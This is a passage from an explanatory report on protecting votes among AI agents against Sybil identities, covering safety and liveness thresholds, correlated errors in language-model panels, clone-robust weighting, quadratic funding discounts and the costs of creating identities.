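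But his model assumes that voters are indifferent to risk, that they do not form coalitions, and that their beliefs about their own influence take a simple linear form. Assuming away coalitions is a serious weakness for a vote among agents, since copies that serve different owners may well cooperate.

### Rules that protect the status quo

Another way to avoid Conitzer's result is to give up neutrality. Suppose an organisation adopts a proposal only if every voter supports it, and otherwise leaves things as they are. A supporter gains nothing from extra identities because they can't cancel an opponent's vote, and an opponent doesn't need them because one vote blocks the proposal. This rule is false-name-proof without randomness, but it gives every voter a veto.

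In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) look for a less extreme rule. It should have safety, meaning that false voters can't force a change that most genuine voters oppose, and liveness, meaning that genuine voters can still make a change if enough of them agree.

Let σ (the Greek letter sigma) be the share of false identities among all voters. In the worst case, every false identity supports the proposal. If half of the genuine voters support it too, it has

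σ + (1 − σ)/2 = ½ + σ/2

of the vote. Requiring more than this ensures that most genuine voters are in favour. With 1,000 honest agents and 100 false ones, a proposal needs more than 600 of the 1,100 votes. Even if all the false agents support it, more than 500 honest agents must agree.

False identities can also vote against a change. With σ at 10%, the threshold is 55% of all votes, so if every false identity votes no, about 61% of the genuine voters must support the proposal. When σ reaches one-third, the threshold is two-thirds, and even unanimous genuine voters can't exceed it. In a vote with 1,000 honest agents, an operator needs 500 copies to block every change, which would cost her $25 at 5 cents each.

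No rule can do better than this limit of one-third. Suppose that 20 of 30 identities vote for a proposal and 10 vote against it, and that 10 of the 30 are false. If the 20 votes in favour come from all the genuine voters, liveness requires that the proposal can win. If they come from 10 false voters and 10 genuine ones, the other 10 genuine voters are opposed, and adopting the proposal would be unsafe because it lacks a majority among genuine voters. The ballots look the same in both cases, so no rule can satisfy both safety and liveness.

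### Estimating the share of false voters

The organiser must know roughly how large σ is. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating it by checking whether a random sample of voters are genuine, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a safety margin. For agents, the check would have to establish whether two of them have the same owner, which is hard to tell from an agent's profile. Sampling would still reduce the work, because the organiser would investigate perhaps a few hundred agents instead of all of them.

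The available figures for the share of false identities among agents are far above one-third. On the agent registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed coordinated Sybil behaviour. On Moltbook, about 17,000 people owned more than 1.5 million agents. If each owner were entitled to one vote, about 99% of these agents would count as false identities. Neither the registries nor Moltbook held a vote of this kind, but with so many extra identities, no threshold would be both safe and live.

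An organiser who underestimates the share of false identities gets little protection. Suppose she assumes that 10% of identities are false and sets the threshold at 55%. An operator who wants to force a change against 1,000 honest agents then needs 1,223 copies instead of the 1,001 that would win a simple majority. At 5 cents each, the copies cost the operator $61.15 instead of $50.05.

The theorem also assumes one vote per identity, so quadratic voting would complicate the estimate. If 900 honest agents spread their credits over four proposals, each casts 5 votes per proposal. If 100 copies put all their credits into one proposal, each casts 10 votes on it. The copies are 10% of the identities but hold 18% of the votes on that proposal, so the organiser would have to base the threshold on the larger figure.

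Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, also accept that some false names will get through. They propose limiting the number of false names, for example with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), and then judging statistically whether the result is likely to be correct. In a vote among agents, CAPTCHAs would keep out the legitimate voters too.

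### Low turnout

Shahaf and colleagues assume that every genuine voter takes part. If many don't vote, false voters make up a larger share of the votes cast, and the genuine voters who do vote may not be typical. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems by adding virtual votes for the status quo.

Suppose an organisation has 100 registered identities, of which 10 are false. Of the 90 genuine voters, 30 do not vote. The organiser counts the 70 votes cast and adds 40 virtual votes against the proposal, which then needs at least 56 of the 70 to win. Even if all 10 false identities vote for the proposal, it still needs votes from 46 genuine voters, a majority of the 90. If all 10 vote against it, the 60 genuine voters who take part can still pass it by 60 votes to 50, including the virtual votes.

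Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the share of all identities that belong to genuine voters who abstain. Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if

3σ + 2μ < 1,

and that adding the right number of virtual votes achieves this whenever it is possible. If the genuine voters who take part are a random sample of all genuine voters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. In the example, the organiser would then need only 10 virtual votes, one for each false voter.

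These conditions are hard to meet at the turnout usual in DAOs. If only 63 of 1,000 honest agents vote, close to the 6.3% turnout that Xia and colleagues cite, the stricter condition fails even without false identities. The weaker condition allows up to 31 false voters. With 32, which cost $1.60 at 5 cents a copy, the rule must add 32 virtual votes against any proposal to be safe. The false voters can cast another 32 against it, so the proposal fails even if all 63 honest voters support it.

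Even if agents show up to vote more reliably than people do, a rule of this kind needs a status quo worth falling back on. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should always have the option of keeping things as they are, because whoever draws up the list of proposals could otherwise force a change that most people don't want. This makes sense for an organisation's budget or rules. But a panel of language models that has to choose between two answers has no status quo to keep, and an organisation with a security flaw shouldn't let the person exploiting it veto the repair.

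### Two chambers and identity quorums

Bennett and colleagues recommend combining quadratic voting with a second test that an attacker can't pass by splitting tokens among identities. In a two-chamber vote, a proposal needs a majority under the square-root rule and another under one token, one vote. They estimate that an attacker could win the first chamber on Uniswap with about $75,000 but would also need about $303 million in tokens to win the second.

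This arrangement protects the organisation against attackers who have many wallets and little money. It protects much less against the very rich, because anyone who can win the token chamber can also split some of her tokens among many wallets and win the quadratic chamber. The quadratic chamber therefore restrains large holders only if they are honest enough to keep their tokens in one wallet.

It also makes blocking proposals cheap, because a proposal must pass both chambers and an attacker can stop it by winning only one. For the same $75,000, she could vote one down in the quadratic chamber even if every honest holder supported it.

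An identity quorum adds a headcount instead of a second chamber. A proposal must win enough votes under the square-root rule and have the support of at least k people with proof-of-personhood credentials. The attacker's thousands of wallets count towards the first requirement but not the second.

This assumes that credentials are hard to buy. If people rent them out for $20 per vote and the quorum k is 1,000, it adds $20,000 to the cost of the attack. The organiser can't raise k without limit, because honest proposals have to reach it too. If only 200 members have credentials, k can be at most 200, and renting that many costs $4,000. An attacker may not need to rent any if k genuine members already like her proposal. An attacker who only wants to block a proposal can ignore the quorum, since it counts only votes in favour.

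## The view that dependent votes should count for less

False-name-proof rules protect a vote from copies by barely responding to majorities. A less drastic approach is to estimate how much each vote depends on the others and discount it accordingly. Ten agents that always vote alike would then count for little more than one, even if ten different people own them.

Pooling votes by owner treats agents with different owners as separate voters, however alike they are. It also reduces a panel of language models to a single vote when one team runs them all. A discount for dependence could give such a panel a sensible weight, but whether the organiser should apply one depends on what they want to find out.

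### Votes on facts and votes on preferences

Some votes pool evidence about a question that has a right answer, such as whether a program contains a bug. Others add up what the voters want, such as whether to spend a budget on a park or a library.

Suppose two agents report a bug. The second report is further evidence of the bug if the agents tested the program separately, but not if the second agent merely repeated what the first one wrote. The organiser only wants to know whether there is a bug, so she wrongs nobody by ignoring the repetition.

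Suppose two people want a park. The second person's wish matters just as much even if she has the same reasons as the first, or got the idea from him, because two people will use the park and the benefit is twice as large. Quadratic voting is a method for votes of this kind. Lalley and Weyl's theorem is about the sum of the voters' gains and losses, which has no term for how similar the voters are.

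Most of the research on dependent votes among AI models concerns evidence.

### How often copies make the same mistakes

The usual argument for majority voting on facts is Condorcet's jury theorem. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai measured how far language models depart from this ideal. They gave 28 models 1,557 items with known answers from four tasks. The models had to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, whether a worked maths solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. Each model approved or rejected every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes.

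They measure dependence with the latent correlation ρ (rho) and assume that a hidden score determines each vote. Part of the score is common to all the agents and the rest is specific to each agent, and ρ is the share of the variation in the score that comes from the common part. The agents err independently when ρ is 0, and equally accurate agents err on exactly the same items when ρ is 1.

Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three barely improved the decisions. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't. Choosing models from different developers therefore helps, but their errors are still far from independent.

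The model also shows how much error remains in an infinitely large group. Let p be the chance that one agent is right, and let Φ(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Agent i has the score

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where W is the same for all agents and εᵢ belongs to agent i, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The agent is right if its score is below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. In a very large group, the εᵢ are as often positive as negative, so most agents are right exactly when √ρ W is below Φ⁻¹(p). The majority is therefore wrong with probability

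Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

If each agent is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, a majority vote among infinitely many agents is wrong 13.9% of the time. A single agent is wrong 20% of the time, so adding an unlimited number of agents removes less than a third of the errors. A majority vote among three independent agents would be wrong only 10.4% of the time. At a correlation of 0.84, the average for reruns of one model, the infinite majority is wrong 17.9% of the time.

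Dependence between votes can make unanimous approval less trustworthy. If agents share more errors on bad items than on good ones, approval by all nine members of a committee can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by eight, because a shared mistake tends to make all nine approve.

Knowing the correlations improved decisions only modestly, though. Li and Hai used half the items to choose how many approvals a committee should require, given how serious each kind of mistake was, and tested the choice on the other half. This cut the average loss by about 16% compared with simple majority. Less than a fifth of that gain came from modelling dependence, and the rest came from taking the seriousness of the mistakes into account.

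The models in this experiment also had to answer in one word, and the researchers turned off reasoning for those they accessed through providers. Agents that can run a program or look up a source might share fewer errors.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A common way to express dependence is the effective number of votes. If n voters have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

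n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara shows that this formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. For other votes it is an approximation.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to 21 AI judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected.

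These correlations are between the errors themselves, so they look lower than Li and Hai's 0.6, which is between estimated hidden scores. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between errors, so the three studies agree rather well.

The evidence is less consistent on what makes models err together. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But after adjusting for the models' ability and the task, Li and Hai found no clear link between family and shared errors on bad items. Model family may therefore be a poor basis for discounting dependent votes.

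When every vote counts equally, a correct answer can also be outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would still be a poor rule, because the outvoted model was usually wrong.

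He and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on features of each debate, such as whether the minority had introduced new arguments. When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. Using another language model to judge the debates gave worse results than keeping the majority's answers, perhaps because the judge was prone to the same errors as the debaters.

### Sharing one weight among near-copies

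The effective number of votes describes a whole panel, but a voting system has to give each voter a weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a way to weight the tests in a benchmark so that several nearly identical tests don't dominate the average. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to posts in a news feed.

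Both papers assume that somebody has supplied a measure of distance between the items. Applied to voters, their conditions for a fair set of weights are roughly as follows:

- Positivity: every voter has some weight.
- Symmetry: voters whose positions are equivalent have equal weights.
- Clone fairness: voters who are close together have similar weights.
- Continuity: if voters move slightly, their weights change only slightly.
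- Locality: adding a near-copy of one voter hardly affects the weights of voters who are far away from her.

The first construction imagines a judge at every point in space, who splits one vote equally among the items within a fixed distance. It works only in ordinary Euclidean space and is slow to compute exactly. The newer one works with any measure of distance. For voters, it has four steps:

1. Choose a distance α (the Greek letter alpha) at which two voters count as unrelated.
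2. For some radius r between 0 and α, connect every pair of voters no further apart than r.
3. Put connected voters into the same class if they have exactly the same connections to everyone else. Give each class an equal share of the total weight and divide that share equally among its members.
4. Repeat this for every r from 0 to α, and average the results.

Suppose α is 1, agents A and B are near-copies, and agent C is at distance 2 from both. When r is smaller than the distance between A and B, there are three classes, so each agent gets a third of the weight. When r is larger, A and B form one class and get a quarter each, while C gets half. The average therefore depends on how far apart A and B are.

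| Distance between A and B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 or more | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In a quadratic vote where each agent has 100 credits, A and B could outvote C by 20 votes to 10. If A and B are exact copies, they share half of the total weight and C gets the other half. Multiplying each agent's votes by three times its weight gives A and B 7.5 votes each and C 15, so the vote is tied. Replacing A and B with a thousand exact copies would leave it tied, because the copies would still share half of the weight.

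Berriaud and colleagues tested the method on an artificial feed of 26 posts, to which an attacker added 20 close variants of one post. With equal weights, the campaign took up nearly half of the feed. With clone-robust weights, its share fell to about that of a few independent posts. They also prove a limit on an attacker's share that doesn't depend on the number of variants, but for this feed the limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

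The method depends heavily on how the organiser measures distance. Suppose 600 agents vote for a proposal and 400 vote against it, and she measures distance by their ballots on that proposal alone. All the supporters then count as exact copies of one another, as do all the opponents. If α is no greater than the distance between the two sides, each side gets half the weight and the vote is tied, just as under a false-name-proof rule with free identities. The organiser therefore has to judge similarity by something other than the ballots she is counting, such as past votes, written arguments or the underlying model.

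In *New Online Communities*, DuPont (2024) used voting behaviour to look for false identities in blockchain organisations. He trained a neural network to find accounts that behave alike and merged them, which shrank the network of voters by 2% to 5%. That figure depends on the features and settings he chose, and it doesn't show how many merged accounts had the same owner.

### Discounts for coordinated donors

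Quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting, has put discounts for similar participants into practice. People donate to projects, and a sponsor provides a pool of money to add to their donations. If a project's donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the formula awards it

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

in total, although real programmes scale the subsidies to fit the pool. A hundred donors who give $1 each bring a project $10,000, while one donor who gives $100 brings it only $100. Splitting a donation among several wallets is therefore as tempting as splitting credits in a vote.

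Separate people can also coordinate, so checking identities doesn't remove the problem. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), an early paper on quadratic funding, calls collusion perhaps the method's greatest challenge, because a programme that wants to build a community can't easily discourage its members from acting together.

Quadratic voting has the same weakness, as the deal among 25 owners showed. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), even two voters can exploit it if each splits their credits equally between both voters' favourite projects. Each project then gets √2 times as many votes as it would if each voter backed only their own favourite. Pooling by owner wouldn't prevent this, but a discount for voters with identical ballots could.

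Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, uses a discount of this kind called Connection-Oriented Cluster Match (COCM). It reduces a project's subsidy when many of its donors have similar donation patterns. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that 89% of Gitcoin's funding rounds since COCM was introduced have used it, distributing over $4 million.

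A simplified version shows how such a discount works. If two donors give $100 each, the formula awards (10 + 10)² = $400. Of this, $200 is their own money and $200 is a bonus for being two people. A system that rated them 90% alike could cut the bonus to $20, for a total of $220. If it rated them identical, they would get no bonus, just as if one person had made both donations. COCM itself uses a more elaborate calculation.

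*Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, by Joel_m and umarkhaneth, reports a simulation based on the records of a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the donations of each of the ten largest donors among up to 100 new wallets, without adding any money. With COCM, 1,000 new wallets raised a project's funding by at most 0.2 percentage points, much less than under the standard formula. They warn that they didn't try every way of disguising the wallets.

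They also explain why no method based only on donations can be completely safe. Suppose a rule always gives the same result whether a donor uses one wallet or two. Donations alone don't show whether Alice and Bob are two people or one person's two wallets, so the rule must treat their donations as if they came from one person. By the same reasoning, it must treat all the donors as one person. Quadratic funding adds nothing to a single donor's donations, so complete protection would abolish the subsidy.

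Results from real rounds are harder to interpret because nobody has a list of which donors were genuine. Joel_m and umarkhaneth calculate that COCM redirected about 180,000 DAI (a digital token worth about a dollar), compared with ordinary quadratic funding and Gitcoin's identity checks. To check the result, a team member rated each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, and COCM moved money towards the projects with higher ratings. The method has at least worked on a large scale. According to *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, the programme's four main rounds had 28,393 donors and a matching pool of $1 million.

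Miller and colleagues justify the discount by arguing that quadratic funding overspends when donors care about one another. Their argument doesn't depend on shared errors. Suppose a garden that receives F dollars gives each of two neighbours a benefit worth 10√F dollars. The best budget is $100, because beyond that an extra dollar adds less than a dollar of total benefit. Selfish donors would reach this amount. If each neighbour cares as much about the other's benefit as about her own, each benefit influences both donations, and the garden gets $400. The total benefit is then also $400, so the net gain falls from $100 to zero.

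Miller and colleagues also imagine two projects, one that benefits two people and another that benefits only one. If a crowd of friends donates to the second project for that person's sake, the project can receive nearly the whole pool.

Copies of an agent fit this example well. They have no stake of their own and donate for their owner's sake, so counting them separately counts her benefit many times. This is a good reason to discount preference votes, but it depends on the copies serving the same person, and similar donation patterns are only a clue that they do.

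Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* shows what can happen when a system relies on that clue. In one round, 207 wallets created around the same time gave similar amounts to a project called Crypto Babes Club and donated to nothing else. If each gave $1, the undiscounted formula would award the project $42,849 (207²). The pattern strongly suggests fraud, but Gitcoin adds that even real donors of this kind would be "really misaligned with the larger community". A group of 207 newcomers who joined to support one cause would therefore lose most of its influence too.

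### Why reports cannot reveal a common source

Perhaps a better measure of similarity could tell copies from people who happen to agree. Bara gives a reason to doubt this, at least for votes on facts. He calls an additional report an epistemic Sybil if it contributes no information beyond what earlier reports already provide. In symbols, a report Z is an epistemic Sybil relative to earlier reports R when

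I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where Θ (the Greek letter theta) is the unknown fact and I measures how much Z would tell somebody about it who already knows R. By this definition, two reports with the same wording can both be valuable, and a report in entirely new words can be worthless.

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and two agents, each right 70% of the time, both report that it is true. If the second agent copied the first, the chance that the statement is true is 70%. If they judged it independently, the chance is

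0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The organiser sees the same two reports in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the right answer in both. Even the best compromise, halfway between the two figures, is off by about 7 percentage points.

Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores that reports share a source. A small language model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies and estimated the total. A program combined the estimates into a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one report on one memo, the range contained the true figure in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so in only 26.3%, because the program treated every report as new evidence and made the range far too narrow.

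Giving the program a record of which reports came from the same memo kept this figure between 85% and 94%. It still fell short mainly because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. When Bara also allowed for these shared errors, the figure stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%.

He then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the program that ignored common sources was right in 40.0% of cases. With 16 different memos, it was right in 92.7%, as often as the program that accounted for common sources. All 16 reports still came from the same model. In Li and Hai's experiment, by contrast, reruns of a model on the same item added almost nothing. A copy that examines new evidence can therefore deserve nearly a full vote, and discounting every copy of a model would also discount that evidence.

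Another experiment tested whether software could tell from the text that reports shared a source. Each of 200 cases had four reports, based on either one memo or four. Bara replaced the explanations in the reports with standard passages, written in either similar or different styles, and left the estimates unchanged. A program then grouped reports whose explanations looked alike. Using different styles instead of similar ones raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Increasing the number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.040, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

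Adjusting the program's similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. At every setting, the program either merged at least 84.6% of pairs from different sources or separated at least 84.6% of pairs from the same source.

This was a deliberately hard test of one program, using passages unrelated to what each agent had read. Ordinary explanations may contain more useful clues. But an attacker could also choose misleading explanations, so the result is still a reason for caution in votes where somebody has a reason to cheat.

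The alternative is to record where each report came from, which Bara calls provenance. Bara cautions that two documents may rely on a common source that nobody recorded, and that participants may hide a shared source if independent evidence gets more weight. How to make honest disclosure worthwhile is still an open problem.

### Varied copies and honest look-alikes

Discounting votes by similarity can miss copies that an attacker has made to look different, and it can penalise people who have no connection to each other.

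Suppose nine honest voters all differ enough to count as unrelated, and an attacker adds ten identical copies. Under clone-robust weighting, the copies share one-tenth of the total weight. If she varies them until each is at least α away from every other voter, they count as ten separate voters and hold 10/19 of the weight, or 53%. She could do this cheaply with language models by giving the copies different writing styles, renting several models, or having the copies disagree on proposals that don't matter to her.

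Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may place copies just beyond the threshold. They answer that posts that differ more may reinforce the same claim less. That is plausible in a news feed, but it doesn't help in a vote, where a ballot counts the same no matter how unusual the argument attached to it is.

An organiser could raise α, so that voters have to differ more before they count as unrelated. This would catch more of the attacker's copies but also discount more honest voters. In the simulated news feed, the method reduced the weight of both the campaign and six similar posts from independent users. Berriaud and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when the measure of distance can't distinguish genuine agreement from coordination.

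Honest voters who use AI agents may look alike only because they bought the same product. Suppose 600 people use agents that run on one popular model, and ten others use ten different models. If the organiser measures distance by model alone, the 600 agents form one class and share 1/11 of the weight, so each of the other ten people has as much influence as all 600 together. Owners would then have a reason to switch to an obscure model, even if it served them worse.

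An attacker could exploit the same rule by running ten copies on ten further models. She would then have 10 of the 21 shares, ten times as many as the 600 people have together. The discount would replace the cost of another identity with the cost of access to another model.

### Why shared errors do not settle the weight of a preference

Li and Hai's correlations measure how often models are wrong about the same items. An organiser can use them to judge how much another opinion on a factual question is worth, because each item has a right answer that doesn't depend on the voters. If 600 people want lower fees, there is no right answer separate from what they want, and knowing that their agents share a model doesn't help the organiser judge how much they would gain.

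The agents may still misreport what their owners want. Suppose 600 agents support a proposal because their model assumes that everyone likes low fees, but 350 of the owners oppose it. The agents cast 600 votes in favour, when the owners would have rejected it by 350 to 250. Reducing the weight of all 600 agents limits the damage, but it gives the owners less say and doesn't restore the 350 votes against. It would be better to ask a sample of owners whether their agents voted correctly, and to let every owner change her agent's ballot.

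There is also a political case for discounting the votes of like-minded people. Support from people who rarely agree may be a better sign that a project serves the whole community, and without a discount a large, well-organised group can take most of a shared budget. In interviews by Miller and colleagues, six of eight people who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. But measurements of errors can't settle how to treat groups fairly. A discount would also apply to a minority with a strong common interest, such as the residents of one flooded street, because they too would look like a cluster.

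Many decisions depend on both facts and preferences. Before an organisation pays for a security repair, it needs to know whether the repair would work and whether its members think it is worth the money. It could hold a separate vote on each question. A panel of agents would assess the repair, and the votes of agents that used the same evidence or tend to make the same mistakes would count for less. The members would then vote on the spending, with one pool of credits for each owner. If 600 members relied on the same faulty assessment, the organisation should correct the assessment and let them vote again, without reducing anybody's credits.

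## What one more identity costs when the voter is software

How much protection a vote needs depends on what an attacker pays for one more voter and on whether anyone can tell that she controls it. The examples so far have mostly assumed a price of 5 cents a copy. That price can stand for several costs, some of which an owner can spread across all her copies.

| Item | Does every identity need its own? | Does the owner pay again for later votes? | Does she get it back? |
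|---|---|---|---|
| Key or account | Yes | No | No |
| Registration fee | Yes | No | No |
| Fee for submitting a ballot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation | Only if the ballots must differ | Yes | No |
| Deposit | Yes | No, if she leaves it in place | Yes |
| Believable history | Yes, but one program can produce them all | Only to keep it up | No |
| Human effort | Yes | Only if the system repeats the test | No |
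| Human credential | Yes, from a different person | Only if she rents it | No |

None of these costs rises with the number of identities an owner holds, unless the organiser can tell which ones are hers.

### Keys, fees and computation

Verlaan and Pouwelse (2026), in *TwoStepDemocracy*, built a prototype in which users of a peer-to-peer program vote on changes to it. They note that one person can generate many cryptographic keys at negligible cost, so their design makes identities costly. They also want people to be able to support a proposal with money without buying votes. These aims conflict if identities can be bought, because a rich user can then get more votes by buying more identities.

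Blockchains charge a fee to record anything. Xiong and colleagues found that the median fee for posting one rating of an agent was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. A rating resembles a simple ballot, so 1,001 ballots might cost about $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base. The replay of Uniswap's votes implied a higher cost of 28 cents per wallet, partly because that figure included moving tokens into each wallet.

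A ballot that needs only a signature takes very little computation. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Identity Creation* that one laptop core could keep about 80,000 identities active when each had to sign a message within two seconds. Running a language model for every ballot would take more computation, but identical ballots don't require it.

### Costs that identities share

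Some requirements look as if every identity has to meet them separately, when a single purchase can serve several. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, model this with a resource such as a phone number. Suppose a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account also costs c for things it can't share. If every account has its own number, g accounts cost g(K + c). If they share numbers, they cost

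K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc,

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

Their worked example uses prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014, so it illustrates the method rather than current costs. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents. An honest user with one account therefore paid 14.57 cents, while someone who verified five accounts with one SIM card paid 3.37 cents per account with a 14-cent card, or 8.97 cents with a 42-cent card. An organiser who assumed every account had its own number would have overestimated the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

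Raising the price of codes can make matters worse, because the honest user pays the increase and the attacker, who buys SIM cards, does not. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better. At the higher SIM price, a limit of three removes the attacker's saving without affecting anyone who has only one account. But the organiser has to see which accounts use which number.

A verified owner who can register any number of agents is an extreme case of sharing. She pays for her credential once, so its cost per agent falls towards zero as she adds agents. The credential limits her votes only if the system also pools votes by owner.

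### When a program does the work

Many older safeguards rely on a person having to spend time on each identity, for example by solving a puzzle, writing an argument or building up a record. With automation, most of that time is spent once, on writing a program that then works for every identity.

Suppose a voting system requires an original argument from each voter. A person who values her time at $15 an hour and needs 20 minutes for each argument spends $5 worth of time per identity. With an agent, she might spend $500 to set up the program and one cent on computation for each argument. The table compares the total cost of each method for different numbers of identities.

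| Identities | Written by hand | Written by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | $500.10 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $510 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $600 |

The agent isn't worth the trouble for ten identities, but for large numbers the $500 hardly matters and each extra identity costs a cent.

This difference also affects how many votes a voter can get by splitting her tokens among identities. Suppose she has 10,000 tokens worth $1 each and pays all her costs from them. At $5 per identity, her best split gives 2,236 votes. With the agent, the shared cost of $500 for the program leaves her 9,500 tokens, but each identity then costs only one cent, and her best split gives 47,500 votes, about 21 times as many.

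A believable history is harder to automate, but the same reasoning applies. Under Johnson's protocol, each false identity has to earn its reputation separately, but this gives little protection if each contribution is cheap to produce. If an agent needed 20 accepted contributions and each took 10 cents of computation, a trusted identity would cost $2. The organisation would at least get 20 useful contributions in return.

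An identity also keeps its history from one ballot to the next, so if it costs $2 to establish and votes in 100 ballots, it costs 2 cents per ballot. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues call such a cost "carried over" and point out that any one-time price becomes small when spread over a long enough period. A limit on how fast identities can register has a similar weakness, because an operator who registers ten a day has a thousand after 100 days.

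### Human effort and human credentials

Repeating the test would prevent an owner from passing it once and voting forever. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes short puzzles that each identity must solve within a few seconds in every period. The puzzle depends on the identity and the period, so nobody can reuse an answer or prepare one in advance. If one person can solve at most five in a period, ten people can keep at most 50 identities active.

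This depends on people remaining better than programs at such puzzles under time pressure. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda treat that as an assumption and suggest changing the puzzles as AI improves. They also acknowledge that AI has been weakening ordinary CAPTCHAs. Relying on this would be risky in a vote among agents, where every participant already has access to a capable model.

Even if the puzzles kept programs out, an attacker might be able to hire people to solve them cheaply enough to make capturing a valuable vote worthwhile. In the phone example, people solved CAPTCHAs for 70 cents per thousand. At that rate, a puzzle that took 20 times as much work would cost 1.4 cents, so a thousand false voters would cost $14 per ballot. Honest owners would also have to be available whenever their agents voted, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

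A personhood credential relies on a person's uniqueness instead of her time. The number of people limits the supply, so copying an agent a thousand times doesn't produce any extra credentials. But a credential usually remains valid after the initial check, so an attacker who acquires one can use it in many votes.

There seems to be no reliable published price for renting one, and the $20 in earlier examples is an assumption.

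### Capital that an attacker has to lock up

Xia and colleagues suggest staked collateral as one possible basis for an agent's uniqueness. Someone who owns two agents would have to fund both deposits at the same time, and automation can't reduce the total. However, the deposits don't show that two agents have different owners.

Tying up the money costs much less than the deposit itself. At 5% annual interest, locking up $10 for a month costs about 4 cents. So an attacker who can borrow the money pays roughly as much per copy as the earlier examples assumed. She can also leave the deposits in place and reuse them in the next vote.

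Deposits stop attackers who can't raise the capital, but they bring back the influence of wealth. If every $10 deposit brings a new allowance of credits, someone with $20,000 gets twice as many votes as someone with $10,000.

### Computation that has to happen at the same time

Processor time is cheap, but nobody can use the same second of it twice. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues use this to limit how many identities an owner can keep active at once. Their scheme relies on a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must follow one another, so that extra processors don't speed it up, although others can quickly check the answer. In each period, it works as follows:

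1. A public source publishes a new random number.
2. Every identity combines the number with its own key to get its own calculation.
3. It must submit the answer before a deadline that is the same for everyone.

The random number prevents an owner from doing the work early, and the key prevents her from using one answer for several identities. The common deadline prevents her from doing the work for one identity after another. In tests, an attacker with eight cores tried to keep 32 identities active and kept exactly eight active in every period.

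Fast hardware gives an attacker only a small advantage. The fastest known ordinary processor does the work two to eight times as fast as an honest participant's machine, and Maleki and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip might be 28 times as fast. With the puzzles that Bitcoin and similar systems use, the advantage is between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold.

The scheme seems better suited to agents than to people, because a program can easily be ready at a fixed second. But it adds little to an attacker's costs. Suppose the calculation takes an honest agent ten seconds and an attacker's hardware is seven times as fast. To keep 1,001 identities active, the attacker needs 143 cores at once. Renting all of them for a minute costs about 4 cents at $0.016 per core-hour, the lowest price that Maleki and colleagues found.

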